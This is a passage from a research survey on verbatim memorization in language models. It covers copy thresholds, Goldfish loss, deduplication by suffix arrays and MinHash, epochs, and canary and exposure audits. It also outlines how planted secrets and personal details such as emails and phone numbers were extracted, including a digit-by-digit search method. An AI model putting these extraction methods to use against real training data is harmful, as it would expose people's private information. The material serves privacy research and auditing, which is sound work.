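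The Hubble passages were too short to show whether a model can memorize a whole chapter. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 8,192-token extracts from out-of-copyright books. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, with 500 extracts at each of several copy counts from 1 to 128, then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an extract. The table shows the longest continuation each model reproduced exactly, in tokens, with the number of extracts in brackets.

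| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3B | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8B | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. With 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, for nearly half of the extracts. Exact recall began at about the same copy count as in Hubble, even though the passages and training data differed.

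These thresholds do not carry over directly to commercial models, which have many more parameters and train on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble dataset. The extra parameters should reduce the number of copies needed for memorization, and the extra text should increase it. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger at that scale.

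### Whether one copy is enough

Huang and colleagues examined the apparent cases in Pythia's original data and also tested single copies directly. They continued training partly trained Pythia models for 200 steps, with a new passage in the first batch only. The passages came from web pages newer than Pythia's training data. The researchers then prompted the models with 8 to 64 tokens from many points in each passage and recorded the longest stretch that the model continued correctly.

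With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled about 12 tokens on average. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the model saw the passage. Recall was lower with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. The set-up probably made memorization easier than usual because the researchers had reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. They note that a reset gives the first few batches too much influence. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model of this size will not memorize an arbitrary long passage from one copy.

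When the researchers shuffled the words of the passages, the models recalled only about five tokens. In further experiments with 20 or 40 copies, the models also usually recalled less of the shuffled text than of the original. Predictable text therefore apparently needs fewer copies, a question the observational studies had left open, and the curves from existing datasets probably exaggerate the effect of copies somewhat. However, shuffled words are an extreme case, so they are weak evidence about the difference between a novel and a licence notice.

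Even text inserted only once had a detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best membership inference method scored between 0.55 and 0.58 on these items, slightly better than guessing. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites the Hubble results and those of Huang and colleagues as evidence that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition.

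*Democratizing AI* (2025) suggests the opposite for much larger models. The researchers continued training finished Llama models on long Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned the articles to four groups of 200, which the models saw zero, one, four or six times. They then gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it could write the last 50 tokens exactly.

| Model size | Articles recalled after one pass | After six passes |
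|---|---|---|
| 1B to 13B | below 1% | below 1% |
| 70B | about 5% | 47% (Llama 2), 67% (Llama 3.1) |

The researchers call recall after one pass "catastrophic memorization" and warn that large models could leak text even from perfectly deduplicated data. Model size had a large effect, but the result does not show that a 70-billion-parameter model memorizes text from a single copy, because the original training data included Wikipedia and these models had probably seen the articles before. The zero-pass group shows how many articles a model could already recite, but the model may have almost memorized others and needed only one more pass to recite them.

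The conditions also favoured recall. The articles appeared in the last 50 steps of training, so the models had very little time to forget them before the test. If each article filled one training example, the articles made up about a third of the text in those steps. A cleaner test would insert new text once, early in the training of a model this large.

Llama 3.1 405B could already recall more than 10% of the articles in the zero-pass group, but it memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. The researchers suspect that it needed different training settings.

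### Where the prompt begins

Nearly all these recall tests prompt the model with text from the inserted passage, usually starting at the beginning. Xu and colleagues found that recall fell sharply when they skipped the opening of an extract and took the prompt from further in. A longer prompt reversed only part of this drop. When the prompt started at the beginning, short prompts worked best in the smaller models, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found that longer prompts extracted more text from GPT-Neo.

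The design may have strengthened this effect. Every extract filled the model's context window, the stretch of text it processes at once, so the opening always appeared in the same position, unlike in copies on the web. Even so, an audit that tests only one starting point could miss text that the model would reproduce from another. The experiments also used base models instead of chatbots, and did not try prompts meant to get around refusals.

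### Training that skips some tokens

The Apertus models, from a Swiss research project, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their developers tried to prevent memorization with a method called Goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced. The version in Apertus works as follows:

1. For each token, the program takes the 50 tokens before it and converts them into a number with a fixed formula, called a hash.
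2. The number decides whether to skip the token. Apertus skipped about 2% of tokens.
3. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but they do not count towards the loss, so it never directly learns to predict them there.
4. The same 50 tokens always give the same number, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model would learn the missing tokens from other copies.

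The loss for a passage of $L$ tokens is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count.

To reproduce the passage, the model has to predict each skipped token from its general knowledge of language. If it gives every learned token a probability of 0.999 and every skipped token 0.1, a 50-token continuation with one gap has a probability of about 9.5%, and a 500-token continuation with ten gaps about one in 16 billion. If the skipped tokens are easy to predict, with a probability of 0.9 each, the probability of the 500-token continuation rises to about 21%. Goldfish loss therefore protects long, unpredictable passages much better than short or formulaic ones.

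Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, tested Apertus on book extracts that they had inserted into the pretraining data 1 to 128 times. They prompted the base models with up to 5,000 tokens and compared the next 500 tokens generated with the original text. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. With 500-token prompts and greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on extracts it was not trained on and 0.188 on those inserted 128 times. Random sampling gave similar results.

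Goldfish loss may not fully explain why Apertus stayed near the baseline. The developers inserted the first set of extracts over roughly 9 trillion tokens, so even 128 copies amounted to about one every 70 billion tokens. At that rate, the 83-billion-token experiment by Xu and colleagues would have included about one copy, and their models needed at least eight for any exact recall beyond 50 tokens. Dilution alone might therefore explain the result, although a 70-billion-parameter model should need fewer copies. To separate the two explanations, the developers would have had to train a matching model with ordinary loss.

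*Democratizing AI* provides that comparison for further training. When it repeated its Wikipedia experiment with Goldfish loss, recall in the 70-billion-parameter models fell to about the level of the zero-pass articles. However, the experiment skipped half of all tokens, compared with 2% in Apertus. It shows that the method can prevent exact recall in a large model, but not how well the milder setting works.

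A determined user could also, in principle, recover more of the text by trying several alternatives at each point where the output goes wrong, because the model still learns 98% of the tokens. The Apertus tests did not include such an attack.

Among the 5% of extracts that Apertus recalled best, those inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those inserted over the next 3 trillion. This is the opposite of the Hubble timing result. But the two sets contained different extracts, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that one set may have been harder to memorize.

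Of the 10,672 extracts, 22 had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. All came from famous texts, such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. Web copies often break lines in different places from the inserted copies. Even one extra line break among the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash, so Goldfish loss skips different tokens in the two copies. The model could then learn the tokens skipped in the inserted copies from the web copies.

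## What removing duplicates does and leaves behind

Goldfish loss leaves the copies in the training data and changes what the model learns from them. Developers more often delete copies before training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open 20-billion-parameter model, reviewed the larger models known at the time. All except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either had been trained on deduplicated data or had too little documentation to tell.

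How much removing duplicates reduces copying depends on which repetitions the software can find. Lee and colleagues developed two methods, one that finds identical passages and one that finds similar documents.

### Finding identical passages with a suffix array

Suppose that the training data consists of three documents:

- **A:** the museum opens at nine on Monday
- **B:** the museum opens at ten on Monday
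- **C:** our guide to the city says the museum opens at nine and closes late

Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long on a web dataset. A suffix array, which is a sorted list of positions in the text, avoids this:

1. The program joins all the documents into one long sequence.
2. It takes the text from each position to the end, called a suffix, and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. It stores only their starting positions, to save memory.
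3. Two copies of a passage produce suffixes that begin the same way, so sorting brings them together. The program reads down the list once and checks how much each suffix has in common with the one before it.
4. If the shared opening is long enough, the program deletes it from one of the documents.

This is the part of the sorted list where the suffixes begin with "the":

| Suffix | Document | Words shared with the previous suffix |
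|---|---|---|
| the city says the museum… | C | – |
| the museum opens at nine and closes late | C | 1 |
| the museum opens at nine on Monday | A | 5 |
| the museum opens at ten on Monday | B | 4 |

With a threshold of five words, the program finds "the museum opens at nine" in A and C and deletes it from one of them. It leaves B unchanged because B shares only four consecutive words with A. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 50 tokens.

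### Finding similar documents with MinHash

The second method compares whole documents. It splits each one into overlapping runs of a few words and calculates the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct runs that two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. With runs of two words, A and B share four out of eight, so their index is 0.5. A and C share four out of 15, which gives 0.27.

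Calculating this for every pair of documents would again take too long, so the program estimates it with a technique called MinHash:

1. A hash function gives each run a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every run in a pair of documents has the same chance of getting the smallest number. The two documents therefore have the same minimum with a probability equal to their Jaccard index.
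2. The program repeats this many times. Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens and 9,000 numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20.
3. If two documents agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group, the program compares them in full. It treats them as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
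4. It joins matching documents into clusters and removes the surplus ones.

In a full comparison, A and B differ by one word in seven, so their similarity is 0.86 and they count as duplicates. A and C have a similarity of 0.36, so they don't count as duplicates. The suffix array gave the opposite result for both pairs, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend using the two methods to complement each other.

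For documents with Jaccard index $s$, the probability of reaching the full comparison is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The probability that the program compares two documents is 99.5% when $s$ is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and 0.04% when it is 0.5. Each changed token can alter five of the five-token runs, so a few scattered edits lower the index quickly. A 500-token article and a copy with ten evenly spaced changes have an index of about 0.82, and the program will almost certainly compare them. With 20 changes, the index falls to about 0.66 and the probability to about 12%, even though 96% of the tokens still match. The suffix array would also miss the copy with 20 changes, because its longest unchanged run is only 24 tokens.

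### How much copying fell

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four datasets.

| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated runs of 50 or more | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| One Billion Word (news sentences) | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

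The creators of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates. RealNews's creators had dropped articles whose first 100 characters matched those of another article. This method misses copies of the same report that open differently, such as when one site begins it with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and another with "(AP)". Many of the near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in a place name, a date or a product. The largest cluster of near-duplicates contained 250,933 documents.

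The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that fell within copied runs of at least 50 tokens. After one epoch, the share was 1.93% for the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% with near-duplicate documents removed and 0.14% with repeated runs removed. Kandpal and colleagues later tested the same models and found a similarly large drop.

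The smaller datasets did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the model trained without repeated runs of text was better at predicting Wikipedia. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse on validation documents that had near-duplicates in C4, presumably because the original model had memorized much of that text.

Models trained on deduplicated data still copied some text. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model trained on the original data with the first 32 tokens of documents that had near-duplicates, it reproduced the continuation, with small differences allowed, more than 40% of the time. Both models trained on deduplicated data also copied these documents more often than unique ones. Carlini and colleagues, who saw no benefit for the most heavily repeated passages, suggest that any method efficient enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some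 duplicates. Models may also copy these documents more often partly because the text is predictable.

Deduplication can also do some harm. Lee and colleagues point out that a credit line often appears on every copy of a text, so deleting repeated passages may leave the model to learn the content without its source. They also warn that deduplication does not make it safe to train on passwords or medical records, because one copy remains.

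### Completing passages after every exact copy is gone

A stricter experiment is to delete every copy of a passage and train again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports such a test with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

1. The researchers trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.
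3. They deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and gave it the same prompts.

They repeated steps 3 and 4 with stricter rules, which also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run with one of the sequences. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training tokens deleted | Deleted sequences the new model completed |
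|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After the researchers deleted only exact matches, the new model could still complete 40% of the sequences. The strictest deletion rule reduced this to about 1% but removed almost a third of the training data, which few developers would accept.

Much of the text the model could still complete existed in other versions. One sequence came from a page that quoted the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting that version left other quotations of the Declaration in place. Another came from an essay-selling site that uses the same advertisement on every page with a different essay title. The researchers searched the training data for near-duplicates of six randomly chosen sequences and found some for all six. In other cases, shorter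 fragments had survived the deletion, or the text followed an obvious pattern. Most of what remained after the strictest rule was patterned text, such as alphabets, times tables and lists of dates. The researchers found no case in which the model had produced a deleted sequence by creative generalization.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match version of the test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The paper removed all verbatim occurrences of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data, and the new model could still complete more than 60% of them.

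These percentages are for continuations of only 25 tokens, and web pages often open with standard text, so they do not mean that a model could recite 40% or 60% of a novel after its developer had deleted the book. Huang and colleagues found the same mixture of templates, variants and patterns among passages that Pythia seemed to have memorized from one copy. An unusual passage with no near-duplicates would probably be much harder to complete after deletion, while a famous speech would be easier because many versions of it exist.

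Cooper and colleagues object to describing such text as absent from the training data. They argue that a near-duplicate is functionally a member of the training set because the model has encountered the content, even if the punctuation differs. They count a sequence as a member if the training data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it. Under that definition, the altered Declaration remained in the dataset. The definition does not cover the alphabets and times tables, so for those they compare the model's predictions with its predictions for similar text from outside the training data.

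The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about whether "member" should mean an exact match. A draft of the deletion paper, which Liu (2025) reproduced on a slide in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, still treats completion as strong evidence of membership. An author who gets a model to complete a long, distinctive passage has good evidence that the developer trained on some version of it, though not necessarily on a particular file. A developer who deletes every exact copy of a passage on request cannot promise that the next model won't reproduce it.

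The deletion paper also tested whether a model can learn a text that its training data never contains intact. The researchers took recent texts of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and trained finished models further on those versions. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. Even a model with 500 million parameters then completed the original exactly. When they instead cut the text into 25-token pieces and surrounded them with random tokens, the models mostly failed to reproduce it. Real datasets don't contain such concentrated sets of altered copies, so these tests show only that a model can combine imperfect copies, not that it often does.

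### How much an altered copy counts

In the canary experiment described in the first section, Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of altered copies, which they call fuzzy duplicates, in more realistic amounts. They trained existing models further on books that contained ten copies of each 100-token canary, and measured memorization with membership inference. In some runs all ten copies were exact, and in others one was exact and nine were altered. If the mixed set had the same effect as 6.4 exact copies, for example, the nine altered copies would have contributed as much as 5.4 exact ones, so each would count as 0.6 of an exact copy.

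The table shows the values for several kinds of change, tested on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to the passage | Value of one altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Pieces reordered so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
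| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The copies in the first two rows share no unbroken run of more than 20 tokens with the original. A 50-token rule would therefore miss them, although each adds most of the memorization that an exact copy would. In the researchers' earlier experiment, four evenly spaced replacements were also enough to escape the 50-token rule, and they weakened memorization only slightly.

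Paraphrases contributed less to memorization than copies containing 15 random words, even though paraphrases preserve the meaning and random words spoil it. The paraphrases that shared the most wording with the original contributed the most. These models seem to have mainly memorized particular sequences of words rather than the ideas behind them, which helps deduplication software that compares only wording. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

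The researchers also checked how closely the models reproduced the canaries under greedy decoding. Altered copies contributed about as much to this reproduction as to membership inference.

To estimate how many such copies survive, Shilov and colleagues examined 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama. Removing near-duplicate documents had already cut that dataset almost in half. They calculated that also applying the 50-token rule would still leave an average of 2,500 altered copies per sequence within 20 edits of the original. If each counts as at least 0.3 of an exact copy, together they would equal 750 or more exact copies. This figure is rough because the experiments used only ten copies at a time, and the researchers searched 5% of the dataset and scaled up the count. They also deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences, so most text will have far fewer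 altered copies. But more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times.

### Repetition through several epochs

Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each passage, and a developer who trains for four epochs uses that copy four times. For a passage that had 1,000 copies, deduplication reduces the number of exposures from 4,000 to four, but a passage that occurred only once still has four exposures.

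Developers repeat some parts of their training data more than others. GPT-3's developers gave extra weight to the parts they considered best, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in recent models. A developer might remove the duplicates of a well-edited reference work and then train on it more often than on the rest of the data. A claim that a training set was free of duplicates is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the model trained on each part.

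Research on how often to repeat data has mostly measured how well the model predicts new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens from C4. The best number of epochs was 59, with or without further deduplication. A developer who followed that result would train the model on every passage 59 times, which could cause a lot of memorization, even in a model this small. The paper compared epochs by loss, so the comparison does not show how much the models memorized.

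The 2026 studies have the same limitation. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for as many as 16 epochs. They found that a penalty for repetition, added to the usual formula for loss, predicted the results well. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the number of different training tokens and $P$ is a constant estimated from the results. Repetition does more damage in a large model with little data. They therefore advise developers with scarce data and plenty of computing power to train a larger model for fewer epochs. In one comparison, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs predicted new text better than one with 700 million trained for ten.

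It is unclear whether this advice would reduce copying. Fewer epochs mean fewer exposures, but larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a passage. Lovelace and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%. Weight decay weakened Pythia's memory of heavily copied passages, so it might also reduce verbatim recall. Lovelace and colleagues measured only loss and performance on language tasks, not how much training text a model can reproduce.

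In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated only part of the training data. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but they ranged from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated many times. In the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, the damage peaked at about 155 repeats, where the model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. When fewer documents were repeated more times, performance on new text partly recovered.

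This recovery is a good reason not to use loss on new text in place of a memorization test. A document repeated thousands of times is presumably easier to extract than one repeated 155 times, even though the model's loss on other text is lower in the first case. The researchers reported held-out loss and did not test this by prompting the models with the repeated documents.

Lee and colleagues measured verbatim output at two points in training. The table shows the share of unprompted output that was part of a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

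| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

During the second epoch, copying rose in both deduplicated models, by about 40% in one and 20% in the other. It fell in the original model, so a second epoch does not always increase copying. The original model copied 10 to 14 times as much as the deduplicated models after one epoch, and 6 to 9 times as much after two. Some of these changes may be chance, because there was only one large model per dataset. Kandpal and colleagues found a larger increase when they doubled the number of epochs for their smallest model.

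## Canary and exposure audits

A developer who has removed duplicates still needs to know how much of the remaining text the model has memorized. Counting copies is unreliable because it misses near-duplicates. The developer can avoid this problem by planting a canary that contains a long random number. That number almost certainly appears nowhere else in the training data, so the developer knows exactly how many copies the model trained on. The developer can also compare the planted number with every other number that could have been drawn.

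*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test on models far smaller than today's. Google has since used canaries to test large models such as PaLM 2.

### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

The test has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a sentence with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the blanks at random.
2. The tester adds the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times and trains the model as usual.
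3. The tester looks up the probability that the trained model gives to the planted sentence, and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number.
4. The tester sorts the numbers from most to least probable. The planted number's position in the list is its rank.

The exposure of the secret, in bits, is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible values}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Nine digits allow a billion values, and $\log_2$ of a billion is about 29.9.

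| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the planted number's rank. An attacker without the model would need about 500 million guesses on average to find the number, while one who works down the model's ranked list would need 1,000 if the number has rank 1,000. An exposure of about 1 is no evidence of memorization, because half of all unplanted numbers would have an exposure at least that high.

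The maximum exposure score depends on how many values the secret could take. For a four-digit code, the maximum is 13.3, which means the model ranks the right code first. For a nine-digit number, the same score means the model ranks the right number about 100,000th.

A model may not output a secret even when the secret ranks first. In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number. But its probability was only about one in 25,000, and greedy decoding would have missed it because the most probable first digit was 0.

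Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that builds the number one digit at a time, always extending the partial number with the highest probability so far. Adding a digit can never raise the probability, so once the most probable candidate is a complete number, no other number can be more probable. The program found a memorized number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. It always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the true maximum because they extrapolate from a sample of the possible values. The search needs the model's probabilities, which chatbot users usually cannot see.

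### How exposure rose with more copies

The number of copies needed for full memorization varied enormously between models.

| Model and training data | Secret | Copies | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 5 MB of financial news | Nine-digit number | 1 | About 30, the maximum |
| English–Vietnamese translation model, 100,000 sentence pairs | Nine-digit number | 1 | About 10 |
| The same translation model | Nine-digit number | 4 | About 30, the maximum |
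| Word-level model, 500 MB of Wikipedia | Eight random words | 5 | Up to 144, the maximum |
| Smart Compose, billions of word sequences | One or three random words | 10,000 | About 10 |

Smart Compose is Google's feature for completing sentences in emails. With three unknown words, the maximum exposure would be above 40, so even 10,000 copies left the secret far from recoverable. One reason is that those copies made up only about one in 100,000 training sequences, the same dilution that the Hubble experiments later measured. The smaller models also trained for many epochs, so they saw even a single copy many times.

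Exposure also depended on training settings. With five copies of the eight-word secret in the training data, models that predicted Wikipedia about equally well had very different exposures. Developers can therefore use a canary result from a trial run to assess the final model only if they train both models the same way.

In the small news model, exposure peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best, so memorization was not just a consequence of training for too long. Weight decay had no effect on memorization in this model, though it did in Pythia.

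### Recovering email addresses and phone numbers

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models would output planted secrets. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Companies often do this with customer records or internal documents.

The dataset had 75,000 ordinary examples of three tasks: classifying news articles, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text. The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that led up to it. They divided these secrets into six groups and repeated the secrets in each group 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they gave the model the preceding text, asked for the missing address or number, and counted the secret as recovered if it appeared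 anywhere in the output.

The experiment used four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. It was repeated with gradient clipping, which limits how far any single example can move the parameters. The table shows the share of secrets recovered with greedy decoding, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
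|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0.2% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| | Clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.8% | 9% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| | Clipped | 0% | 0.4% | 5% | 41% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| | Clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 6% | 83% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |
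| | Clipped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45% |

The models trained for three epochs, so five copies gave 15 exposures and 50 copies gave 150.

Each group contained different secrets, so the heavily repeated ones may have been easier to recover. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets with different numbers of copies. The model recovered none of them with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten, 95% with 20 and 98% with 50. This is strong evidence that repetition itself caused the increase.

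The differences between models are harder to interpret because they changed with the training settings. In a separate set of runs, the researchers chose the settings that gave each model the best task performance. With ten copies of each secret, Gemma-3-1B leaked 94% of the secrets, up from 1%, and VaultGemma leaked 96%, up from none. LLaMA-3.2-1B now leaked the least of the four, at 69%. Gemma-3-1B also leaked about 30% of the secrets that had a single copy, although this varied a lot between runs. How many copies are safe for one of these models therefore depends on how it is trained.

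Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but protecting only this stage did not stop the model from memorizing details in the data later used for fine-tuning.

Clipping delayed recovery in LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B but did not prevent it at 50 copies, and in Gemma-3-1B it made recovery at 50 copies more common. Clipping limits each example separately, so 50 copies can still push the model in the same direction 50 times.

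In a third version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy, which combines clipping with random noise. With epsilon set to 5, they recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts, and none when they sampled ten outputs per secret. They also recovered none at epsilon 3 and 8.

But the noise also made the models worse at their tasks. VaultGemma's accuracy on the sentence task fell to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three answers, so it may have leaked nothing partly because it had learned so little. Gemma-2-2B is better evidence for the method because it also leaked none of the secrets but still scored 74%, compared with 86% under clipping alone.

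### Which secrets the model gives up

An audit would be more useful if its scores identified the particular records at risk. Noor and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen secret recovered from the model has a higher score than a randomly chosen secret that was not recovered. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | AUROC for predicting recovery |
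|---|---|
| Loss on the secret | 0.69 |
| Exposure | 0.69 |
| A recent membership inference method | 0.54 |

These figures combine ordinary and clipped training across all four models. For individual models, exposure ranged from 0.51, almost useless, to 0.75. The membership inference method did much better at its intended task, distinguishing planted secrets from unplanted ones. In the runs with the best task settings, it scored above 0.96 on three of the four models. A developer could therefore identify a model's training records almost perfectly and still have little idea which ones it would output.

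This seems to contradict *The Secret Sharer*, where exposure predicted extraction almost perfectly, but the two studies calculated exposure differently. Carlini and colleagues compared each secret with other values in the same sentence. Noor and colleagues compared each one with canaries that had different surrounding text, so a secret could have high exposure because its context or format was easy to predict. That would also explain why exposure did no better than plain loss. The attacks also differed. The search program looks for the value with the highest total probability, whereas greedy decoding fails if a single token is wrong.

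Some of the gap may be unavoidable. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that a secret can score highly on loss-based tests without being extractable, and vice versa.

### How the choice of canary changes the result

Developers who planted canaries in large models have generally reported little memorization, while outside researchers have extracted training text from such models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suggest that the results differ because developers plant random canaries, which may not be easy to memorize, whereas the outside researchers find whatever the model memorized best.

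To test this, they planted some canaries of several kinds, held others out, and used membership inference based on the model's loss to tell the two groups apart. Each canary was an ordinary piece of text followed by a one-token secret, and each planted canary appeared about once during fine-tuning. The table shows the share of planted canaries that the test detected when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the held-out ones.

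| Model | Random token | Rare token | Token unlikely to follow the previous one | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4% | 15% | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | 4% | 11% | 20% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41% | 49% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 50% | 52% | 28% |

A new token is one that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary and used only in canaries. Ordinary training never teaches the model to predict it, so the canary's effect is easier to detect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an auditor using random canaries would have detected 4% of them, while one using new tokens would have detected 50%. But no kind of canary was best for every model, and in Llama-3.2-1B random tokens worked better than new ones.

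The training method also affected detection. The figures above come from models trained only on the loss for the secret. When the researchers instead used the loss for the whole text, as pretraining does, detection of new tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 50% to 13%, and detection of random tokens fell to 0.8%, no better than chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, nearly doubled detection of new tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and made its predictions only slightly worse.

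Auditors also use membership inference to check claims of differential privacy. The theory gives an upper limit on epsilon, the measure of possible privacy leakage, and a successful audit gives a lower limit. For versions of GPT-2 trained with an upper limit of 4, random canaries gave an average lower limit of 0.09, which suggests almost no leakage, but canaries made with new tokens gave 0.97.

Panda and colleagues measured detection and did not try to extract the secrets. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that the best canary for one purpose can be a poor one for the other. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Enron emails that included 3,000 planted canaries, each 60 tokens long and repeated 1 to 30 times. They generated some canaries by sampling from a language model at high temperature. The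 text is odd but readable at moderate settings and looks almost random at the highest.

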